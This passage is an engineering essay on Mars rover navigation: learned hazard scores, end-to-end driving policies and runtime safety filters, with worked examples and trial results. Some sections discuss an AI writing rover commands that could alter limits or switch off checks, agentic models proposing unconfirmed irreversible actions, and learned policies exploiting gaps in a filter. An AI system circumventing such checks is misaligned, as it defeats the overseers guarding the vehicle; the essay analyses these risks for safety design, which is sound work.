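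A waypoint can expose the rover to such ground over a much greater distance. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* gives ENav's view as up to 15 m, whereas a set of waypoints directs the rover over hundreds of metres. If a waypoint lies behind impassable rocks, AutoNav finds a detour or the drive ends early. If the route crosses a flat stretch of loose sand, AutoNav has no geometric reason to leave it. The main onboard protection is then the slip check, which reacts only after the wheels have begun to slip.

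The one correction Anthropic describes concerned sand ripples. Nobody knows whether the rover would have got into trouble on the original route. But the onboard terrain check gives the least protection against this kind of hazard, and people noticed the ripples because they had better pictures than the model. The keep-in zones could have helped only if whoever drew them had also recognised the sand. The simulation can predict slip only as well as its description of the soil allows.

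The two learned components also differ in what they can change. The network produces numbers that ENav uses for sorting, and it cannot alter ACE's limits. Claude wrote commands, which rover drivers also use to set limits and switch checks on and off. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Claude changed any limit. But a future system that writes complete command sequences could do so unless the software rejects such commands or a reviewer notices them. JPL had time for that review because the model worked on Earth before the drive. The December drives are therefore weak evidence about a learned planner that has to act on Mars before anyone reviews its output.

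### Recognising sand by its appearance

Engineers can also use learning to recognise hazards that a geometric check misses. JPL's Soil Property and Object Classification system (SPOC) is a neural network that labels the type of terrain in each part of an image. *Overcoming the Challenges of Solar Rover Autonomy* (2018) describes two versions. One sorted each pixel of HiRISE's orbital images into 17 classes and helped choose Perseverance's landing site. It reached high accuracy even though experts had labelled only a small part of the images. The other was trained on images from Curiosity's navigation cameras and labelled the pictures from the rover's first 938 sols.

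Classifiers of this kind need many labelled examples. JPL's AI4Mars collection has about 326,000 labels on 35,000 images from Spirit, Opportunity and Curiosity. *Towards Safer Planetary Exploration* (2024) lists its four categories as soil, bedrock, sand and big rocks. A classifier trained on these labels can tell flat sand from flat rock, which neither GESTALT nor ACE can do.

The label "sand" is only a rough guide to how dangerous the ground is. Opportunity drove over many sand ripples before one trapped it. A rule against entering sand would have prevented that accident but also closed off much of the plain. A more lenient rule would need an estimate of slip, which these labels do not include. Labels based on appearance would probably also have failed to distinguish between the two slopes at Larry's Lookout.

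Lighting, weather and hidden obstacles can also make classifiers based only on camera images unreliable, according to *Learning Surface Terrain Classifications from Ground Penetrating Radar* (2024), which argues for combining different sensors. *Overcoming the Challenges of Solar Rover Autonomy* points to thermal inertia, a measure of how quickly ground warms and cools. The density of sand, the size of its grains and how firmly they stick together affect both its thermal inertia and how much a wheel slips. Researchers have used thermal inertia to improve slip predictions on sand.

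When a terrain classifier only advises rover drivers, they may still catch its mistakes. Curiosity's team used one this way to look for ground that was gentler on the wheels. If the rover uses the classifier's labels to accept or reject a path, part of the safety check is learned, and classification errors can let the rover drive onto dangerous ground.

### A learned limit inside ENav

*Learning to Drive on Mars* trains a network on driving data instead of human labels. It uses 43,000 images from about 500 sols of Perseverance's driving, along with measurements of slip, tilt, suspension angles and acceleration. The method projects the rover's later wheel tracks back into images taken beforehand, so the network can connect the appearance of a patch of ground with how much the rover slipped on it.

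For each point in a new image, the network estimates three values of slip. It expects the true slip to fall below q₁₀ in 10% of cases, below q₅₀ in half of them and below q₉₀ in 90%. The hazard score is

max(q₉₀ − q₁₀, q₅₀)

If the three estimates for a patch of bedrock are 2%, 5% and 10%, the range from lowest to highest is 8 points, so the score is 0.08. For an unfamiliar surface with estimates of 5%, 15% and 60%, the middle value is still low, but the score is 0.55 because the network is so uncertain. Ground scores badly if the network expects high slip or can't make a confident prediction. This is a sensible precaution, but it works only where the network's uncertainty is realistic, because a confident but wrong prediction still gets a low score.

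ENav averages these scores over each cell of its map. A high average adds a penalty to paths through the cell, and an average above a fixed maximum excludes the cell entirely. ACE still tests the remaining paths, so the learned scores can rule out ground that would pass ACE but cannot override an ACE rejection.

With this arrangement, if the network misses a patch of sand, the rover still has the protection it has today, as long as nobody loosens the other limits because the network is there. False alarms can still cause harm by closing a good route and pushing the rover onto a worse one. Averaging the scores within a cell can also hide small hazards. If a quarter of a cell scores 0.8 and the rest 0.1, the average is only about 0.28.

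The network was tested on 35 sols of driving kept out of its training data. It had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.695. For every 1,000 points labeled unsafe, it would flag 695 and miss 305, while also flagging about 137 safe ones. A patch of sand covers many points in an image, so the network may detect a patch even if it misses some of them. Still, a 30% miss rate is far higher than engineers would accept from the only check on a hazard.

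The test provides even less evidence about the most dangerous ground. A point counted as unsafe if it belonged to a protruding rock or if its slip was in about the top tenth of the measurements. Much of that slip was probably mild. One hazard given as an example is a dune where slip reached 30%, half of Curiosity's usual limit for a single measurement. Perseverance rarely experienced very high slip, largely because its drivers and ENav avoided ground that looked bad. Such careful driving leaves a network with fewer examples of the accidents it is supposed to prevent.

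To make up for this, the researchers also trained the network to separate the wheel tracks from rocks and ripples that the drivers or ENav had intended to avoid. These examples reflect a judgement about the ground, so some of the avoided places may have been safe.

They then connected the network to a version of Perseverance's flight software on a test rover with the same wheels and suspension. The rover's small computer was not powerful enough to run the network, so a separate machine ran it and sent back the results. The rover steered around several boulders, and the network worked on images from Earth although it had been trained only on Martian ones. But the ground was mostly flat and the obstacles were large rocks, which stereo cameras can already detect. The trial did not show whether the learned limit would keep a rover out of soft sand.

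Engineers would also have to retest a limit on the learned score after each round of training, even if the limit itself stayed the same, because a retrained network could give the same ground a different score. A score of 0.5 depends on the training data, the cameras and perhaps the light, whereas twenty degrees of tilt means the same on every slope and after every software update. Engineers would also find mistakes harder to trace than with GESTALT, because a network's score does not break down into separate measurements.

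The planner in *OWLS* (Ku, Tevere and colleagues, 2026) gives the learned score a still larger role. A vision-language model, which relates images to text, scores every pixel of a single camera image against a written description of ground a rover can cross. The planner projects the scores onto the ground, treats them as permitted speeds and looks for the fastest route. The planner needs no training on labelled terrain, and people can describe a new kind of ground in words.

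Ku and colleagues tested the system on a real rover indoors and off-road, and on simulated Mars and Moon rovers over 200 artificial terrains. The system senses its surroundings only through a camera, and it uses the same scores to decide which ground to favor and which to avoid. If the model mistakes loose sand for firm soil, the planner may send the rover across it at full speed, with no separate measurement of the terrain ahead to reveal the mistake. GESTALT also relied on a single map, but engineers had written the rules behind it and could inspect them.

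## Learned navigation policies with a fixed safety filter

ENav lists its candidate paths before the rover moves, so a safety check can test them. An end-to-end policy is a neural network that turns camera images and other readings directly into a motion, with no intermediate hazard map or ranked list of paths for engineers to inspect. Huang and Gao (2026), in *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking*, trained such a policy to dock a simulated lunar rover with a landing module. It receives up to a minute of images from one camera, plus an overhead view assembled from earlier images, and returns ten waypoints 80 cm apart. It learned from about 53 hours of simulated driving by a planner that knew where every hazard was.

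Learned policies have also driven physical rovers on Earth. *Sim2Dust* (2025) describes a policy trained in simulation that drove a rover in a lunar-analogue facility without retraining. In *Learning All-Terrain Locomotion for a Planetary Rover with Actively Articulated Suspension* (2026), a neural network steered a prototype over a rock field along a route set in advance.

Without a separate check, learned navigation policies can collide often. *MonoMPC* (2025), which proposes a rival method, reports from its own test that NoMaD, a general navigation model, hit something in 81.6% of 60 runs, although the goal was straight ahead and visible from the start. Engineers can put a safety filter between the policy and the wheels, and there are three main designs.

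### The Simplex architecture

A vehicle with a Simplex architecture has two controllers. An advanced controller, which may be a neural network that nobody can verify, normally drives. A simpler, trusted controller takes over when a monitoring program detects that the vehicle is about to leave the set of recoverable states. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines these as the states from which the trusted controller can keep the vehicle safe from then on.

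Suppose a test rover is driving at 1 m per second towards a ditch, and its brakes can reduce its speed by 0.2 m per second every second. Its stopping distance is

v² / (2a) = 1² / (2 × 0.2) = 2.5 m

If the monitor runs ten times a second, the rover can travel another 0.1 m between checks, so the monitor has to hand over control at least 2.6 m from the edge. Until then, the monitor does not restrict the policy's driving.

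The trusted controller in this example can only brake. That is enough because Simplex does not require the two controllers to have the same capabilities, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out. The reactive checks on Spirit and Opportunity resembled a very basic Simplex design, with a stop in place of the trusted controller.

The design works best when engineers can calculate the recoverable set accurately. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, note that a cautious estimate of this set restricts the advanced controller more than necessary. They recalculated the set for current conditions, and their system kept a robot with an imitation-trained controller safe when they introduced faults.

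Someone or something also has to decide when the policy may drive again. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional design, the trusted controller stays in charge permanently. They added a rule for switching back and retrained the neural controller after it had proposed something unsafe. On Mars, people decided when driving could resume, usually within a sol or two.

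### Shielding

A shield uses a model of what each action can lead to and removes the unsafe ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes placing the shield either before the policy, where it gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the policy, where it replaces the chosen action only if that action is unsafe.

The model divides the world into states and gives the probability of each outcome of each action. In an example from *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a simulated agent crosses a grid with slippery ground beside lava. Before training, a program calculates once the lowest achievable probability of ever entering the lava after each action. The designers choose how much risk to allow. With a 5% limit, the agent could not drive along the edge if that carried a 10% risk even with perfect choices afterwards, but it could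 turn inland if that carried a 1% risk.

GESTALT's veto also removed bad arcs before the program compared the rest, but it checked only the next arc. A shield of this kind accounts for everything that could follow a move, so it can reject one that looks harmless but leads somewhere with no safe way out. This requires a model that is much harder to build. A small grid is easy to describe completely, but a model of open Martian terrain has to leave things out, and the shield assigns no risk to hazards missing from the model.

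### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function, h, measures how far a vehicle is from leaving its safe set. It is positive inside the set, zero on the boundary and negative outside. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) sets out the general theory, and *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the condition in its common linear form:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The positive constant α sets how quickly the vehicle may approach the boundary. If the vehicle starts inside the safe set and always meets this condition, it stays inside. If the policy's command meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the closest command that does.

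Take the test rover again and put the boundary of the safe set 1 m before the ditch. Let h be the rover's distance from that boundary in metres. Driving forwards at speed v reduces h at the rate v, so dh/dt = −v, and the condition becomes

v ≤ αh

With α = 0.5 per second and a policy that always commands 1 m per second, the filter acts as follows:

| Distance from boundary (h) | Highest permitted speed | Actual speed |
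|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 2 m/s | 1 m/s |
| 2 m | 1 m/s | 1 m/s |
| 1 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.2 m | 0.1 m/s | 0.1 m/s |
| 0 m | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |

Once the rover is 2 m from the boundary, the remaining distance h shrinks as 2e^(−0.5t). The rover is 0.74 m away after two seconds and 0.27 m away after four, and in theory it never reaches the boundary.

This calculation assumes that the rover can slow down as fast as the filter requires. At h = 2 m it would have to decelerate at 0.5 m/s², but its brakes can provide only 0.2 m/s². With full braking from that point, it would need 2.5 m to stop and would end up half a metre past the boundary. A smaller α of 0.2 would start the slowdown at 5 m and keep it within the brakes' limit, but the rover would drive slowly over a much longer distance.

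In *SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026), the filter predicts whether a four-legged robot could still stop without hitting anything. The robot measures distances in 120 directions, and the filter predicts the clearance in each direction at 20 moments during an imagined stop, for a total of 2,400 clearances. The robot succeeded in 73.3% of trials on one real course and 76.7% on another.

The model of the ground can also be wrong. If the rover slides towards the ditch at 0.1 m per second on top of its commanded speed, dh/dt becomes −0.5h − 0.1, and h settles at −0.2 m. *Beyond Safe Execution* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a general version of this result for a filter that works in steps. If the filter lets each step reduce h to no less than ρ times its previous value, and modelling errors reduce it by at most a further ε, the vehicle never goes more than ε / (1 − ρ) past the boundary. With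 ten steps a second, the sliding rover has ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01 m, which again gives 0.2 m.

A bounded error therefore requires a fixed extra margin, and the metre between the boundary and the ditch is ample. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) reports the same effect on a real delivery robot. The robot's barrier values occasionally fell slightly below zero, but it hit nothing because its designers had set the boundary some distance from the obstacles.

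The three guarantees depend on different things being true:

| Design | Model | Sensing | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | The recoverable set is right for the vehicle and ground | The monitor knows the vehicle's state to within its margin | The trusted controller works from every recoverable state |
| Shielding | The model includes every important outcome, with realistic probabilities | The shield can tell which state the vehicle is in | Every state the vehicle can reach has at least one acceptable action |
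| Barrier function | The effect of a command on h is known to within a fixed error | The filter can calculate h from what the vehicle measures | The vehicle can always carry out some command that meets the condition |

None of these assumptions mentions how the policy works. All of them can fail on soft or unseen ground.

### Trials with and without a filter

Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*, tested a filter on a real wheeled robot in a lobby, a library and an outdoor area. They used three learned policies that steer by camera, and people walked through the scene as moving obstacles. Each policy drove ten times in each place without the filter and ten times with it. Added up over all 180 runs, the results were:

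| Outcome | Without filter (90 runs) | With filter (90 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 37 | 62 |
| Hit a fixed object | 22 | 9 |
| Hit a person | 29 | 10 |
| Ran out of time | 2 | 9 |

Collisions fell from 57% of runs to 21%. This is a large improvement, but still far from the collision-free navigation that the barrier condition is meant to ensure. The filter was a neural network trained in simulation to imitate a barrier-function filter that had exact positions, and it carried no formal guarantee.

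The camera-based copy prevented fewer collisions than the exact filter it imitates. In simulation, 47% of runs without a filter ended in a collision, compared with 8.5% with the exact filter and 13.9% with the copy. The exact filter still failed partly because Yoo and colleagues had it ignore anyone who had not appeared in the robot's recent images. Mars rovers don't encounter pedestrians, so the figures for fixed objects are more relevant. These were 25.4% without a filter, 1.2% with the exact filter and 3.1% with the copy.

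Li and colleagues trained a policy for a small uncrewed ground vehicle on 24 demonstration drives by a person, then let it keep learning while a filter based on barrier functions corrected its commands. On a course with one of the demonstrated routes blocked, the correction rate was 4.3% for the original policy and 0.7% for the final one. With the filter switched off, the final policy completed all 20 runs on that course and 19 of 20 on a bend it had not encountered before, where the original policy completed 11.

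The team also ran a conventional controller with the same kind of barrier conditions and no learned policy. It completed only 17 of the 20 runs on the new bend, and in at least one of the other three it hit the second of two obstacles. A formal safety condition does not prevent collisions when its assumptions do not hold.

The closest trial in a planetary setting was a simulation in which the planner chose tasks instead of wheel motions. In *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a general-purpose AI model plan repairs and deliveries for a rover at a lunar base. The two kinds of irreversible action were handing over cargo and pulling a module out of a live power unit. A fixed program let the rover try reversible actions based on the model's assumptions, but blocked each irreversible action until sensors or people on Earth had confirmed every condition for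 it.

In 58 runs with this program, the model proposed 23 irreversible actions while a condition was still unconfirmed, including four that the researchers had planted. The program held back all 23, and the rover did nothing hazardous. Under a more permissive rule, which blocked an action only if a condition was known to be false, the rover carried out all 21 such proposals in 36 runs, and eight were hazardous. On the harder missions, the stricter program raised the median mission time by 24%, from 801 to 991 seconds.

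Driving is harder to divide into reversible and irreversible steps. Spirit's last drive into soft sand at Troy was irreversible, but nobody could have marked that metre of ground beforehand. If the rule covered every metre where driving might be irreversible, the rover would have to test all of them.

*CARE* (2025) reports that adding a collision-avoidance layer to two learned models lengthened real robots' paths by up to 4.27% and their travel times by up to 23.89% in ordinary navigation. Success with the layer still depended heavily on the learned model. On one robot, the better model reached all of its goals with the layer, up from 70% without it, while the weaker model reached 50%, up from 20%.

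### How a learned policy differs from the rovers' planner

When GESTALT rejected an arc, engineers could trace the decision to one cell and one measurement. Huang and Gao's policy contains a model with about four billion parameters, and they say its failures can be hard to attribute because its internal representations are not directly interpretable. Engineers who see the rover hit a boulder may still not know whether the network failed to detect it, got its distance wrong, or detected it but steered badly, and each fault would need a different correction.

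Unfamiliar conditions also affect the two kinds of planner differently. On the smooth soil at Opportunity's landing site, GESTALT's stereo program mostly left gaps in its map, which engineers could see and handle. An end-to-end policy returns waypoints for any image, however unfamiliar. Huang and Gao trained theirs only on clean images and then tested it with dust on the simulated lens. The rover hit a hazard in 10 of 100 runs under normal conditions and in 42 of 100 with 50% dust. They suggest training the policy to stop when it is very uncertain.

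However, their comparison system did worse. It built a hazard map and applied fixed geometric tests modelled partly on ENav, and with the same dust it hit a hazard in 65 of 100 runs. This shows that explicit rules give little protection when the map they use is wrong. It was not a test of GESTALT or ENav, because the comparison system's image processing also relied on neural networks.

Retraining is a problem more specific to learned policies. If an engineer lowers GESTALT's step limit from 20 to 18 cm, the ratings change only where steps are large enough to matter, so regression tests can concentrate there. Retraining adjusts weights that the network uses in every scene, so it could change the rover's behavior anywhere. In *Escape Without a Recipe* (2026), researchers trained a simulated Mars rover five times to free itself from deep sand, using the same method with different random seeds.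 Success rates ranged from 28.1% to 81.3%. All five policies beat the best scripted controller, which succeeded 21.9% of the time, but testing one policy would not have reliably predicted another's success rate.

More training can also make a policy worse. In simulation, Li and colleagues continued training a policy with a simpler method that omitted their safeguards. The policy's rate of safe success without the filter fell from 70% to 42%, and the filter had to correct it 37% of the time instead of 3%. A filter can contain such a decline only if it can reliably handle more than ten times as many dangerous proposals.

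A learned policy may also steer towards hazards that the safety check misses. Suppose 5% of a plain is soft sand that passes every geometric test. A planner that ignores sand will route the rover over it for roughly 5% of the distance. If training rewards speed and the sand is the smoothest permitted surface, a learned policy may route the rover over sand for most of the distance. The unchanged check would then fail more often, because its failure rate depends on where the planner tends to go.

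This requires only a reward and enough experience with the filter, not any intention by the policy. Yoo and colleagues could not have observed it, since they trained their policies without the filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) finds that a policy trained with a filter learns to avoid needless overrides, but the same experience could also teach it which dangerous actions the filter lets through. To check for this, engineers would have to test the policy on hazards the filter is known to miss.

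### Three thousand drives

Testing the complete vehicle is the obvious alternative to reading the policy's rule, but it takes a great many drives. If each drive fails with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of n drives without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 1,000, this must be no more than 5% when p is exactly 1 in 1,000:

0.999^n ≤ 0.05

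n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

About 3,000 drives in a row must therefore succeed. If one fails, the required total rises to about 4,700 drives. Curiosity attempted 738 drives in its first seven years, and at that rate 3,000 would take 28 years. Li and colleagues' vehicle made 20 successful runs, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

Even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 drives is not very safe for a rover that cannot be repaired. Over 738 drives, it would give a 52% chance of at least one failure.

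Simulation can supply a large number of trials. Huang and colleagues ran 21,000 simulated trials in which the rover's observations were always correct, and the rover took no hazardous actions. Taken at face value, this puts the failure rate below about 1 in 7,000. But a simulator tests only the hazards its designers included. Real drives are also not fully independent, because drives on the same plain share the same soil and similar light.

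Retraining would normally restart the count, since the tests covered a policy that no longer exists. Here a fixed filter has a strong practical advantage. Suppose tests show that the policy proposes a dangerous motion in at most 1 drive in 20, and that the filter misses at most 1 in 50 of these. If the two errors are independent, the vehicle fails in at most 1 drive in 1,000. Testers need about 60 drives without a dangerous proposal to support the first figure and about 150 staged hazards without a miss for the second. After retraining, they could in principle repeat only the 60 drives. (Two separate 95% limits give somewhat less than 95% confidence in the product.)

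### Two replies from supporters of fixed filters

A filter can be justified without understanding the planner. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) extend this to the backup controller in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. Their checks test proposed commands while the vehicle is running and use no inside knowledge of either controller. In a simulated group of F-16 aircraft, the method provably prevented collisions even though the neural networks occasionally put out unsafe commands.

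This reply is sound to the extent that the filter's assumptions hold. It does not address gaps in the check, because a proof about the commands a filter blocks does not cover hazards missing from the filter's model.

Supporters can also point out that nobody proved the rovers' software correct, and that some of its bugs reached Mars. It would be unreasonable to require a proof of correctness for a learned policy when the scripted software before it flew without one.

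Engineers could correct an error such as Spirit's waypoint bug without disturbing the rest of the program. With a neural network, they could retrain it with added examples of the failure, but would then have to check whether anything else had changed. The comparison therefore supports using learned policies under a safety filter more than it supports trusting them as much as the rover's program.

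### When policy and filter share a camera

The calculation with 60 drives and 150 hazards assumed that the policy and the filter err independently. If glare keeps both from detecting a rock in the rover's path on one drive in 200, the vehicle fails at least that often, which is five times the rate the multiplication gave. Yoo and colleagues' filter is vulnerable to this problem because it uses the same camera as the policies it corrects.

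The protection a barrier function provides depends on how accurately h is measured. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) warns that a command based on an estimated state can break the safety condition if the filter ignores the error in the estimate. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) enlarges the unsafe area by the current uncertainty, which nearly eliminated the collisions that occurred when the filter treated its estimates as exact. This works only while the error is moderate, because with a large enough error no motion can be proven safe. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) notes that a barrier with enough allowance may be difficult or impossible to find as the error grows.

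Huang and colleagues tested their program with false readings and found no hazardous actions in 5,000 trials with up to 2% of sensed values wrong, two in 1,000 trials with 5% wrong, and four in 1,000 with 10% wrong. These errors were random, however, whereas a dirty lens produces the same error repeatedly.

The Mars rovers' reactive checks partly solve this problem, since they need no camera and could also constrain a learned policy. They respond late, but a rover moving at 4 cm per second can often still stop in time. A vehicle moving at several metres per second needs a second forward-looking sensor, such as radar or a laser scanner, that does not fail in the same light or dust as the cameras.

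### When the filter blocks all progress

In the worked example, a rover whose policy keeps commanding it forwards creeps towards the boundary and stays there, safe but unable to reach its goal. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) shows mathematically that a filter can create resting points and endless loops that the original controller did not have. Shields have the same limitation. *Safety through Permissibility* (2024) stresses that they prevent unsafe actions but do not guarantee that the agent learns to solve its task.

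In Yoo and colleagues' simulated lobby, the exact filter reduced collisions with one of the three policies from 30% of runs to 4%, but the share of runs that ran out of time rose from 32% to 47%. Corrections can also lead to more corrections. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out that they may push a policy into situations that were rare in its training, where its next proposal is likely to be worse.

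In cluttered surroundings, there may be no command that meets all of the filter's conditions. *A Closed-Form Dual-Barrier CBF Safety Filter for Holonomic Robots* (2026) lists this as a limitation and suggests relaxing the conditions slightly, which gives up part of the guarantee. Huang and colleagues found a more severe form of this problem when they required confirmation before every action, including reversible ones. Their simulated rover could not read a serial number while holding an object, and could not put the object down until it had confirmed that the space was free. No valid plan existed in 29 of the 30 such situations they examined.

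When Spirit or Opportunity reached a dead end, operators on Earth could find another route the next sol. A vehicle without that help needs a fallback, such as a slower route planner that takes over after the safety filter blocks several moves.

### When stopping is not safe

A stopped Mars rover could usually wait for at least a few sols, but for many other vehicles stopping is immediately dangerous. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, and a car that stops in a fast lane may cause the kind of collision its safety filter is meant to prevent.

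Such vehicles need a fallback that keeps them moving. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps military aircraft from flying into the ground. Its trusted controller rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. The monitor therefore has to act while the aircraft still has enough height for the manoeuvre, much as the test rover needed 2.5 m to brake.

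Even a ground vehicle cannot always stop. *Dom, cars don’t fly!* (2025) deals with off-road vehicles that leave the ground when they cross rough terrain at full speed. While such a vehicle is in the air, its brakes cannot stop it, and it has to control its attitude to land safely. A safety filter would have to prevent the jump or confirm before take-off that the vehicle can land safely.

Grip also matters because it determines a vehicle's stopping distance. Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, explain that a safety calculation normally holds only for the conditions it was made for. They trained a network to adjust the calculation for friction and track shape, then used it to filter the control of a full-sized car close to its handling limit. Lap times differed by only 3.1% between three versions. The filter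 still needs a realistic friction value, which a rover on unfamiliar soil has trouble obtaining before its wheels slip.

A fallback that keeps the vehicle moving also needs more information than one that stops it. A parked rover can wait with its cameras covered in dust. An aircraft needs attitude data to pull up, and a car needs a view of the road to reach the roadside. If the policy failed because a camera was blinded, a fallback that depends on that camera will fail too.
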